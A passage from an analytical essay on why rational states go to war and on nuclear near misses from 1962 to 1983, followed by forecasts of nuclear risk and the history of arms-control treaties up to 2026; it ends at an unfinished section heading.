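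Suppose that states A and B dispute something worth 100. A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, the winner would take everything, and fighting would cost each side 10. War is then worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is better than war for both. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width is the sum of the two sides' costs, here 20. In general, if A's chance of winning is *p* and the costs to A and B are *a* and *b*, the range runs from *p* − *a* to *p* + *b*, with everything measured as a share of the prize.

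The result requires only that the states can divide the prize, or compensate each other for it, and that neither enjoys gambling. They may disagree about who would win, as long as both understand that there is a true probability. By the definition used here, war in this model is a coordination failure if the states could have reached and kept one of these splits.

Nuclear war would be so destructive that almost any settlement is better. If each side stood to lose 1,000, even giving up the whole prize would be far better than fighting. But states can compete by running a risk of war instead of starting one. A crisis with a 1 per cent chance of that war carries an expected loss of 10 for each side, the same as the war in the earlier example. Schelling calls this kind of pressure "the threat that leaves something to chance". A government enters a situation it can probably escape, and relies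 on the other side's fear that it won't. The bargaining model is therefore more useful for explaining nuclear crises than deliberate nuclear war.

### Secrets and bluffs

In the example, suppose B wrongly thinks that A has only a 30 per cent chance of winning. B then expects a war to be worth 70 − 10 = 60, so it will concede at most 40. A will not accept less than 50, so no deal exists that both would sign.

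A mistake about who would win does not by itself solve Fearon's puzzle, because the two sides could correct it by comparing what they know. They fail to do so because each has private information and reasons to misrepresent it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and a good plan. Telling the Russians that its army was strong would not have convinced them, and explaining the plan might have ruined it.

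States can also agree about who would win and still misjudge each other's willingness to fight. Suppose A still has a 60 per cent chance of winning but does not know whether war would cost B 10 or 30. B will accept a demand for 70 in either case, but a demand for 90 only if its costs are high. If A thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that B's costs are high, the tougher demand is worth 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74 to A, which is better than a certain 70. If A is rational, it therefore accepts a 40 per cent risk of war. B cannot fix this by announcing that its costs are low, because it would make the same announcement if they were high.

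Something similar happened in July 1914. Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering" from St Petersburg. The German chancellor concealed how strongly he supported Austria, partly to avoid looking like the aggressor. Fearon suggests this concealment may have delayed a firm British warning until 29 July, when it was much harder for anyone to back down.

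A signal is believable only if a state unwilling to fight would hesitate to send it. Examples include mobilising troops and making a public promise that would be humiliating to break. Unfortunately, these signals often work because they make war more likely. They can reveal a state's resolve while also making it harder for the state to compromise.

### Promises that will not hold

Two states with perfect information could still fight. Suppose that A and B will divide a prize worth 100 tomorrow, and that each would lose 10 by fighting. A's chance of winning a war is 60 per cent today but will be 90 per cent tomorrow. Tomorrow A will accept no less than 90 − 10 = 80, so B will get at most 20. B can expect 40 − 10 = 30 from fighting today, so it attacks. A would prefer to promise B 35 today, because the remaining 65 is better than the 50 that A expects from war, but nothing would stop A from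 demanding more tomorrow.

This is a commitment problem, and it leads to preventive war. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not expect the rival to attack later. His main example is Germany's worry about Russia's growing army in 1914, though he doubts it was enough to cause the war by itself, since German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would give way. The American generals who wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had the bomb faced the same temptation.

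The problem can also arise even if power stays constant over time, provided that striking first gives a large enough advantage. Suppose A wins 75 per cent of the time if it strikes first, but only 45 per cent if B does. Attacking is then worth 75 − 10 = 65 to A and 55 − 10 = 45 to B. A settlement would have to give them at least 65 and 45 to keep both from attacking, but that adds up to 110, and the prize is worth only 100. No peaceful split can last in either example because A's chance of winning shifts by 30 points, more than the 20 that war would cost the two sides together.

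Fearon thinks first-strike advantages are rarely this extreme. The rivals of 1914 had lived in peace for years with the same weapons. More likely, he thinks, a smaller advantage narrows the bargaining range and makes other problems harder to solve. He is also sceptical of Schelling's reciprocal fear in cases where each side would attack only if it expected the other to, arguing that two states in such a stag hunt could easily solve it by talking. That seems too optimistic. In the assurance table, a state that plans to arm still does better if its rival shows restraint, so it would promise restraint whatever it intended to do.

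A third kind of commitment problem arises when the thing in dispute is a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to demand more. This led to a war that both countries had wanted to avoid. Disarmament poses the same problem, since each weapon a state gives up weakens its position in later talks. That helps explain why the order of steps mattered so much in 1946.

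Models of this kind were about war, but the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have since used similar reasoning to explain why states so rarely agree to limit arms.

### Stakes that cannot be split

Some disputes, such as which of two princes should be king, seem to allow no compromise. Fearon accepts that such disputes could cause a war between rational states but doubts that they often do. The winner can usually pay the loser or give way on something else. In 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid fighting over it. Rivals can also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families reportedly did with construction contracts. When states refuse such solutions, it is usually because of domestic politics or custom.

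Powell (2006) goes further and argues that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem. In the example above, a lottery that gave A the whole prize 60 per cent of the time would be worth 60 to A and 40 to B, so both would prefer it to war. But the loser of the draw would have nothing and could still fight, which would be worth an expected 50 to A or 30 to B. The lottery fails because neither side can commit to accepting the result.

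Slantchev (2005), in *Causes of War*, counts indivisibility as a separate cause and adds the "costs of peace". Staying armed costs money every year, so a state may prefer one war that ends the rivalry to paying for deterrence indefinitely. This matters in an arms race, where the costs of peace keep growing. Powell's view of indivisibility is more useful for choosing a remedy, though, because it identifies the need for something that makes the loser keep the bargain.

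### What the rational model leaves out

Critics of the rational model can point to leaders who reason badly. In 1949 a senator asked Secretary of State Dean Acheson whether a country with no plans for aggression had any reason to fear the new NATO alliance. Acheson said no and quoted the biblical saying that the guilty flee when nobody is chasing them. Jervis uses this exchange to show how a government that thinks its peaceful intentions are obvious will treat an opponent's alarm as proof of guilt. More information may not help leaders who interpret it all to fit what they already believe.

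Fearon does not deny this, but argues that nobody can tell how much irrationality matters without first working out what rational states would do. He also gives some evidence for the critics' view. If secrets about military strength were a major cause of war, rational leaders should become less confident of winning when an opponent refuses to back down. He knew of no clear case in which leaders had done this during a crisis, although they often changed their minds about how willing an opponent was to fight. Disagreements about who would win may therefore result more from poor judgement than from secrecy.

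Another objection is that wars are chosen by leaders rather than states, and a leader may gain glory or stay in office while soldiers and taxpayers bear the costs. Suppose war would bring A's leader a personal benefit worth 15 instead of a cost of 10. That leader will settle for no less than 75, but B will concede at most 70. The bargaining range disappears, even though A's citizens and B would be better off with a deal. Fearon considers such motives very important in practice but leaves them out because he wants to know whether war would still occur without them.

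The theory may also be unable to explain much about any particular war. Secrets and unenforceable promises are always present in international politics, even when there is no war. In *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), the political scientist Erik Gartzke argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why one dispute turned violent is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Fearon had already conceded part of this, but argued that researchers need to identify the mechanisms before they can ask what sets them off. His own example of July 1914 shows the difficulty, because he finds bluffing, first-strike pressure and fear of decline all at work in the same month. The theory is more useful for identifying what a remedy would have to change than for predicting when war will come.

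### What each cause would need

| Obstacle | What could help | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| **Low confidence between states that both prefer restraint** | Weapons that survive an attack, inspection, small steps, an obvious point of agreement | Promises that a state would make whatever it intended |
| **Private information and reasons to misrepresent it** | Evidence the rival can check, or a go-between able to protect secrets | More talk |
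| **First-strike advantage** | Changes to weapons that make waiting safe | Proof of peaceful intentions |
| **A coming shift in power** | Slowing or sharing the shift, or outside enforcement | Accurate forecasts |
| **Indivisible stakes** | Compensation, or a lottery whose result is binding | A fairer proposal alone |
| **Misperception** | Advice that challenges what leaders assume | Information that leaders can explain away |
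| **Leaders who gain from war** | Making leaders bear more of its costs | A better deal for the country |

Some of these remedies conflict. Evidence of military strength can correct a rival's overconfidence, but if it reveals where the missiles are, it can also increase the advantage of striking first. This transparency-security trade-off gives a state a good reason to refuse inspection even when it has nothing to hide. Forecasts can also do harm. B might have waited and reached a settlement if it had not known that A's chance of winning would rise to 90 per cent.

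Commitment problems are the hardest to solve from outside because no world government can force great powers to keep their promises, but states can make those promises easier to keep. A rising power can limit the growth of its own strength or pass some of it to its rival, and Fearon notes that European states sometimes compensated one another for territorial gains in this way. States can also agree to change their weapons. Schelling (2005), a reprint of a 1960 essay, calls for military collaboration with potential enemies to make war less likely. In Schelling's models, a rich state might even benefit from paying to improve its rival's warning system, since its own safety depends on the rival not mistaking something harmless, such as a seagull, for a bomber.

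A mediator may be able to suggest a settlement or keep a secret, but would need further power to make either side honour an agreement. If a leader prefers war to any deal on offer, neither mediation nor inspection removes the motive. The remaining options are to deter that leader or to change how war would affect them politically at home.

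## 1962 to 1983: crises and false alarms, and competing explanations of the danger

Schelling's householder and burglar might shoot each other even though neither wants a fight. Five episodes between 1962 and 1983 provide much of the evidence on whether nuclear powers have come close to doing the same. Some grew out of a real dispute and others began with a technical fault, so they also help show how much of the danger comes from a failure to coordinate.

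### Cuba and the submarine B-59

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was secretly installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. In return Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Both leaders evidently preferred this bargain to war, so the main danger was that fighting would start before they reached it.

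Kennedy was bargaining without knowing that there were Soviet nuclear warheads in Cuba. *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022), from the National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified documents, reports that the warheads were there from 4 October to 1 December and that American intelligence never detected them. Some were for short-range weapons that Soviet troops could have used against an invasion, which several of Kennedy's advisers favoured. Fearon's model includes private information of this kind, but here the Soviets were hiding a strength that might have deterred an attack if the Americans had known about it.

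Neither leader knew what was happening on B-59, one of four diesel submarines the Soviet Union had sent towards Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. On the night of 27 October it had to surface to recharge its batteries among the American ships and aircraft hunting it. The National Security Archive (2022) used Soviet submariners' recollections to reconstruct what happened next. Aircraft passed 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, shone searchlights at it and fired more than 300 shells close by. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought that war had begun. He ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway down. Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, was still on the tower. He saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him down. The order never reached the officer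 in charge of the torpedo.

The submariners kept this secret for decades, and the men who later reported Savitsky's order had not been on the tower to hear it. Arkhipov was on the tower, but in a 1997 talk he said only that a captain in that position could have dived by instinct and then considered himself at war. Savitsky's shock is therefore better established than his order to prepare the torpedo.

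Better coordination would probably have made the incident less dangerous. Washington had sent Moscow a notice explaining the signals its navy would use to make submarines surface, but Soviet submariners later said it never reached them. Passing it on would have taken almost no effort, although the notice would not have explained the gunfire. The two leaders' messages took hours to arrive, which is why they set up a hotline the following year.

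### The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at several American command centres showed a Soviet attack by 1,400 missiles (the National Security Archive's figure). The warning came from NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks. Newspapers reported that someone there had loaded a training tape by mistake. But the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) says that technicians were testing software that simulated an attack, and that it somehow crossed into the live warning display. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the failure.

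Ten fighters took off, along with the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. The alarm ended because the radar sites detected no missiles. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that tension with Moscow was low, so officers doubted the warning from the start. NORAD had asked for a separate computer for tests before the incident, but its superiors had refused for lack of money.

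The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote secretly to President Jimmy Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The American reply called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable", wording that the State Department's own adviser on Soviet affairs thought insulting. No treaty could have kept test software off the screens, but the two governments already had a secret protocol on emergency nuclear messages, signed in 1976. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes that protocol. Even with it in place, the two governments quarrelled over tone instead of treating the error as a shared problem.

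The next serious alarm began at 2.26 in the morning on 3 June 1980. NORAD continuously sent the other command centres a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. According to Hart and Goldwater's report to the Senate, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), a faulty chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. The bomber command's display showed 2 missiles and then 200. In less than two minutes, the command was ordering crews to start their engines. Its display later showed 2,020 missiles, while the Pentagon's showed 220 that had supposedly already landed.

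These contradictions helped expose the error, and the satellites and radars had detected nothing. Officers ended the alert after about half an hour. The error recurred on 6 June, even though NORAD had installed a program to catch the fault. In *False Missile Alert* (1980), a U.S. Department of Defense memorandum to Carter, Defense Secretary Harold Brown called the situation "very serious". He remained confident that people would stop a launch, but worried that repeated false alarms would lead them to ignore a real one.

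During one of these alarms, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, came within a minute of calling the president to report 2,200 incoming missiles. Robert Gates, a former member of the White House staff, dated the alarm to November 1979, but Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. The later date fits better because Brzezinski's assistant first reported about 250 missiles and then 2,200, and the 1980 displays showed a similar jump.

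Coordination could not have prevented the chip from failing, but it might have mattered if Soviet officers had noticed American bombers starting their engines and raised their own alert. When reporters asked about such a chain reaction, an unnamed American defence official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

### Petrov's five missiles

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and soon afterwards four more. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. According to the World Economic Forum's *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war*, technicians could not find the missiles on radar, and Petrov doubted that anyone would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as missile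 launches.

Petrov made a good judgement under great pressure, but nobody knows whether he prevented a nuclear war, as popular accounts often say he did. He could not have launched anything himself, and it is not known what his superiors would have done with a different report. Miles points out in *The War Scare That Wasn’t* that the General Staff accepted his conclusion straight away. Commanders who expected an attack would probably have questioned it.

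Petrov's reasoning would not have exposed every false alarm. The American screens of 1979 showed 1,400 missiles, as they might have in a full attack. An independent source of information would have been more dependable, and coordination between the two sides could have helped provide one. Schelling had suggested that a state might gain by improving its rival's warning system. In September 1983 such help was politically unlikely, because the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board earlier that month.

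### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO headquarters rehearsed the procedures for using nuclear weapons in an annual exercise called Able Archer. Oleg Gordievsky, a Soviet intelligence officer secretly working for Britain, reported that Moscow feared the exercise was cover for a real first strike. Leonard Perroots, a US Air Force intelligence chief in Europe, saw Soviet-bloc forces increase their readiness and advised against matching them. He later became convinced that war had been close. In 1990 a presidential advisory board concluded more cautiously that Soviet military leaders "may have been seriously concerned" about a surprise attack.

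Miles uses archives from across the former Soviet bloc to argue that the exercise was not a near miss. East German officers knew its plot in advance, and their spy at NATO headquarters saw no preparations for war. Soviet officers were listening to the circuits that would have carried a real order to use nuclear weapons. The Soviet bloc ended its alert on 9 November, the day the exercise reached simulated nuclear use. When the Politburo met on 15 November, it discussed only domestic business.

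Miles has the stronger evidence, since the opposing case depends heavily on Gordievsky and on American documents, which are a poor guide to what Soviet leaders thought. But Miles's case is not beyond doubt, because Russia has kept most of the relevant intelligence files closed. Reports of Soviet fear could have real effects even if they were false. Reagan took them seriously when senior CIA officials did not, and Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021) argues that this did some good.

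If Miles is right, Soviet-bloc governments were calm partly because their spies and listening posts gave them evidence that the exercise was only an exercise. Agreed openness, through advance notice and invited observers, would have reassured them more dependably.

### Accidents in complex organisations

Three of the five episodes began with a machine, which suggests that the danger comes more from inside the rivals' own organisations than from relations between them. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a general theory of such failures in *Normal Accidents* (1984). In a complex system, small failures combine in ways nobody has foreseen, and if the parts are closely linked, the trouble spreads before anyone understands it. Extra safeguards make the system more complex and can create new ways for it to fail. The political scientist Scott Sagan applied this theory to nuclear weapons in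 *The Limits of Safety* (1993).

The alarm of 3 June 1980 fits the theory well. NORAD sent out its stream of zeros as a safeguard, to show that its lines were working, and a broken chip turned those messages into an attack warning. Sagan also criticises officials for blaming cheap chips and wrong tapes instead of the organisation. The GAO's *NORAD’s Missile Warning System*, a report by the auditors of the US Congress, found that the system fell short of its mission's requirements because of poor management and an attempt to adapt unsuitable computers.

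The reply is that the larger system worked. American officers assessed possible attacks in three stages, and only the last brought in the president. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 first-stage meetings in the eighteen months to June 1980, but only four alarms reached the second stage and none reached the third. They concluded that the June alarms had not brought the United States close to nuclear war.

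Sagan answers that the alarms came at lucky moments, and the same Senate report gives an example. On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and the unusual track of one of them led to a second-stage meeting. If that launch had coincided with the chip failure eleven weeks later, real sensor readings would have seemed to confirm the false ones.

The accident theory is compatible with the claim about coordination, because a false alarm is dangerous only if someone might act on it. An American officer who saw a warning of British missiles would suspect a computer fault. A warning of Soviet missiles was believable because the two countries were enemies, and urgent because each feared that a first strike would destroy its weapons or kill its leaders. Agreements that reduced this fear would have given officers more time to check warnings.

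But states can also gain time on their own. A country with missiles safely hidden at sea does not have to fire its land-based ones before a warning is confirmed. The nuclear analyst Bruce Blair argued that the United States weakened its own safeguards in the late 1970s, when it made launching under attack part of its war plans. It could have reversed that decision without Soviet agreement.

### Deterrence as a solution that already works

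Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international politics, thought the danger was much smaller than either of these accounts implies. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981), he argued that the destruction a nuclear war would cause is so obvious that even reckless leaders become careful, and that a modest force that can survive an attack is enough to deter one. If he was right, the superpowers had already found a stable arrangement, and much of their arms race was more wasteful than dangerous.

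The best support for this view is how leaders behaved. Kennedy and Khrushchev compromised once war looked likely. Miles reports that in 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of Soviet intelligence, told his East German counterpart that the Americans were "not building factories and palaces in order to destroy them". Andropov led the Soviet Union during both 1983 episodes.

However, deterrence works on someone who is deciding whether to start a war, and Savitsky thought the war had already started. The threat to retaliate also requires forces that can act quickly, which makes mistakes more dangerous. Waltz's best answer, which is plausible but untested, would be that even a nuclear torpedo need not have led to a general war, because both governments would still have had every reason to stop.

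### Who can order a launch

The literary scholar Elaine Scarry, in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), blames the danger on a form of government that lets one leader kill millions without the consent of the legislature or the people. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on American nuclear war plans, described a different loss of control in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017). He reported that President Dwight Eisenhower had secretly authorised several senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if they lost contact with Washington, and that some had passed the authority further down. In both accounts, a very small group could decide to use nuclear weapons without answering to anyone else.

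During the false alarm that woke him, Brzezinski believed the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, too little time for any legislature to meet. But B-59 supports the case for involving more people, since the presence of a second senior officer seems to have prevented the launch of a nuclear torpedo.

The usual objection to requiring a vote is that a slow decision would weaken deterrence. This is a good argument against a vote before retaliation if a country's weapons might not survive an attack. It is much weaker for a first strike, because the government chooses the timing. A better objection is that wider consent would not correct bad information. Legislatures have voted for many wars, and one that saw the same false warning as a president might reach the same wrong conclusion.

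### Aims that no mechanism can reconcile

Khrushchev secretly put missiles in Cuba and his government lied about them, so the crisis is hard to describe as a simple misunderstanding. The United States had sponsored an invasion of Cuba in 1961 and was still trying to overthrow its government. In December 1979, the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, weeks after Brezhnev complained about the false alarm. On this view, mistrust between the superpowers was often justified, and better communication would only have given each side a more accurate picture of the threat it faced.

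Rivals with hostile aims can still share an interest in avoiding nuclear war. The bargain of 1962 did not require Kennedy and Khrushchev to like each other or give up their larger ambitions. None of the five episodes shows a superpower leader who preferred a serious risk of nuclear war to every available deal. Aggression remains a good explanation of why the crises arose and why neither side would reveal its secrets to the other.

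Most of these explanations are compatible because they concern different stages on the way to a war. Hostile aims and mutual fear keep the weapons ready, organisations produce false warnings, and the rules of command determine who can act on them. The strong versions do conflict. If Waltz is right, there is little left to fix, and if the two sides' aims are irreconcilable, no available outcome would be better for both. The coordination account explains Cuba well and some of the tension around Able Archer. It explains why the three technical alarms were dangerous but not why they happened.

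### What eighty years without nuclear war can prove

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but this does not show that the yearly risk is tiny. If the chance of nuclear war is *p* each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one war in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Over 80 years, this is about 55 per cent if the yearly chance is 1 per cent, and about 8 per cent if it is 0.1 per cent.

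The chance of 80 years without a nuclear war was therefore 45 per cent at the higher rate and 92 per cent at the lower one. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should now favour the lower one by about two to one, which is far from conclusive. The record is stronger evidence against very high rates. At 5 per cent a year, the chance of 80 years without a nuclear war would have been less than 2 per cent.

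Counting near misses does not establish how likely war was either. If each of the five episodes had a 1 in 20 chance of leading to war, the chance that at least one would was about 23 per cent. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance, the total was only 0.5 per cent. Historians cannot tell from the episodes which figure is closer, since each shows both that an error occurred and that something stopped it. The risk has also changed over time, so even a perfect estimate for the Cold War would not apply today.

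### Asking experts and forecasters

The other approach is to ask people for their judgement. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), Williams, Karger and colleagues asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The participants answered two surveys a month apart and explained their reasoning in writing, spending a median of nine hours in total. The median estimate was 5 per cent among the experts and 1 per cent among the superforecasters. A sample of the American public gave 10 per cent.

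The experts' figure averages roughly 0.25 per cent a year over about 20 years, and the superforecasters' averages 0.05 per cent. Earlier surveys asked about different events, so the figures in the table do not show a trend.

| Year of survey | Event | Who answered | Median estimate | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1997** | Use of nuclear weapons in combat by 2047 | 11 nuclear experts | 29% | 0.68% |
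| **2005** | A nuclear attack within ten years | 79 security experts | 20% | 2.2% |
| **2022** | Nuclear weapons kill a tenth of humanity by 2050 | 12 experts | 3.4% | 0.12% |
| **2022** | The same | 88 superforecasters | 1.8% | 0.06% |
| **2024** | At least 10 million deaths before 2045 | 110 experts | 5% | 0.25% |
| **2024** | The same | 41 superforecasters | 1% | 0.05% |

These numbers summarise opinions and do not measure a frequency. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were resolved within a few years, and nobody can check whether their skill extends to a war that has never happened. Most participants in 2024 lived in the United States or Western Europe, and very few came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes a later pilot study of how far skilled forecasters and subject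 experts agree on the chance and consequences of nuclear use.

People can at least see where they disagree when they give probabilities as numbers. Before the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961, American military chiefs put its chance of success at 30 per cent but told Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean that success was likely.

Participants in the 2024 survey also thought that a war between Russia and NATO would triple the risk, while the prospect of summits between rivals did not change the median forecast. The experts expected a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states to cut the risk by 25 per cent. They expected a 20 per cent cut if each of those states reviewed its own systems for ways a weapon might be used by accident. The superforecasters expected cuts of 15 and 10 per cent. The first policy requires coordination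 and the second deals mainly with organisational failure, so the experts seem to have taken both explanations seriously. The experts gave each policy only a 15 per cent chance of adoption.

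## 1963 to 2026: what arms control achieved and how it lapsed

The communications network that the experts favoured in 2024 would extend the idea behind the hotline, a direct teleprinter line that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban crisis. Over the next half-century the two governments negotiated a series of agreements, each of which settled one question and left others open.

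| Agreement | What it fixed | What it left open | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hotline (1963)** | A direct written link between the two governments | All weapons | In use |
| **Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963)** | No nuclear tests in the air, in space or under water | Underground tests | In force |
| **Non-Proliferation Treaty, or NPT (1968)** | No new nuclear-armed states, and a duty to negotiate on disarmament | The size of existing arsenals | In force |
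| **SALT I (1972)** | The number of missile launchers, for five years | Bombers, and warheads per missile | Expired in 1977 |
| **ABM Treaty (1972)** | At most two missile-defence sites each, later one, with 100 interceptors per site | Offensive weapons | Ended in 2002 |
| **INF Treaty (1987)** | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Similar missiles on ships and aircraft | Ended in 2019 |
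| **START I (1991)** | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers each | Short-range weapons and stored warheads | Expired in 2009 |
| **New START (2010)** | 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers each | Short-range weapons and stored warheads | Expired in 2026 |

The Partial Test Ban needed no inspectors, because fallout from open-air tests drifts across borders and can be detected abroad. The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree on a ban on underground tests because they disagreed over the number of inspections. Both countries moved their testing underground, and each carried out more tests after 1963 than before.

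The two treaties of 1972 complemented each other, one limiting missile defences and the other missile launchers. A defence too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles that survived a first strike, which could make striking first more tempting. The limit of a hundred interceptors per site left little danger of that. But SALT I counted launchers at a time when the United States was already fitting several warheads to each missile, and the Soviet Union soon did the same. As Schelling's arithmetic implies, such missiles make a first strike easier even if the number of launchers stays the same. No treaty in force limited the number of warheads they carried until START I took effect in 1994, 24 years after the United States first deployed them. This delay is good evidence for the premise that agreement grows more slowly than destructive knowledge.

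The NPT has a better record. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. American alliances and the expense of a bomb programme are also part of the reason. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it.

### How many warheads the treaties removed

The world had about 70,300 nuclear warheads at the peak in 1986 and about 12,187 at the start of 2026, a fall of 83 per cent. These estimates come from *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, which Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) update for the Federation of American Scientists. The total includes retired warheads waiting to be dismantled.

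| | Deployed long-range warheads | Military stockpile | Total with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Russia** | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| **United States** | 1,670 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| **China** | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| **France** | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| **United Kingdom** | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| **India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea** | 0 | 510 | 510 |

Officials often credit recent treaties with the fall in nuclear stockpiles, but Kristensen and colleagues object that most of it happened in the 1990s. An article in *Foreign Affairs* gives arms control much more credit. It attributes a cut of about 80 per cent in the American and Russian stockpiles to the agreements, according to *Arsenalul nuclear al SUA, din nou în discuție*, a summary in the Romanian newspaper *Adevărul*.

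A rough calculation supports the more modest view of New START. The previous treaty allowed each side to deploy up to 2,200 long-range warheads. Lowering the limit to 1,550 removed at most 650 on each side. Together, these cuts equal about 2 per cent of the worldwide fall in warhead numbers since 1986, although the two treaties counted warheads differently.

The earlier treaties did more. They limited or eliminated missiles and bombers that carried warheads, but none required anyone to dismantle the warheads themselves. In the autumn of 1991, George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev withdrew thousands of short-range nuclear weapons through parallel announcements, without a treaty or inspections. The American stockpile had also shrunk by about a quarter between 1967 and 1986, when no treaty limited warheads.

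The end of the Cold War therefore probably explains most of the fall, but no one can calculate its exact share, because the INF Treaty came first and helped to end the Cold War. The treaties also made the cuts harder to reverse, since a country that has destroyed its missiles and silos needs years to replace them.

The decline in nuclear warheads has nearly ended. The number available for military use reached its lowest point, 9,272, in 2017 and has since risen to 9,745, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). The total is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they had already retired.

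### Do treaties change what states do?

Sceptics conclude that arms control mostly ratifies what states already want. The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that rivals can agree on arms control only when they do not need it. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom added in 1996 that states may keep their treaties mainly because the treaties require little beyond what those states would have done anyway.

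The 2002 treaty closely fits this description. In November 2001 George W. Bush announced that the United States would cut its deployed long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200. The treaty he and Vladimir Putin signed six months later set the same range and included no inspections of its own.

The INF Treaty fits less well. It required the Soviet Union to destroy 1,846 missiles, compared with 846 for the United States, and to let American inspectors watch. Gorbachev wanted to spend less on the military, but he would hardly have given up more than twice as many missiles without getting something in return.

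Defenders of arms control reply that a treaty makes each side's forces more predictable, which is useful even if it does not change the number of weapons either side wants. Suppose Russia intends to deploy 1,550 warheads with or without a treaty. American planners who cannot inspect Russian forces may think the number is anywhere between 1,400 and 2,200, and prepare for 2,200 to be safe. Russian planners then respond to the American increase. New START prevented much of this guesswork by allowing each side up to 18 inspections a year, as Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) notes. The two countries carried out more than 300 in all.

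The end of New START will provide some evidence on whether treaties only ratify limits that states would have kept anyway, as sceptics argue. If so, the US and Russian arsenals should stay near the old limits. In *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks armaments, expects both countries to deploy more warheads in the years ahead, partly by loading more onto existing missiles. That would count against the sceptics, although China's growing arsenal would also give the United States a reason to deploy more.

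### Why the rivals could agree

Most of these agreements involved only two parties. Each could see what it was getting in return, and no third country could block the result. Even for the NPT, which nearly every state joined, the Americans and Soviets wrote much of the text together.

The two sides were also roughly equal by the time they limited their arsenals, unlike in 1946. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had caught up in land-based missiles, so a common limit would no longer leave either side permanently inferior.

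Unlike the Baruch Plan, the agreements after 1963 dealt only with particular tests, missiles or defences and did not try to settle the wider dispute.

The same governments also expected to keep dealing with each other, which can sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma. From 1972, the two sides could raise suspected violations privately in a standing commission before making public accusations.

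A recent scare could also help. The hotline and the Partial Test Ban came within ten months of the Cuban crisis, and the INF Treaty came four years after the alarms of 1983. A scare was not essential, since the treaties of 1972 came during a period of better relations. There are too few cases to tell which of these conditions were necessary.

Some limits held even when US-Soviet relations were bad. The Senate never ratified the 1979 SALT II treaty after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but both sides mostly observed it until 1986.

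### How the system came apart

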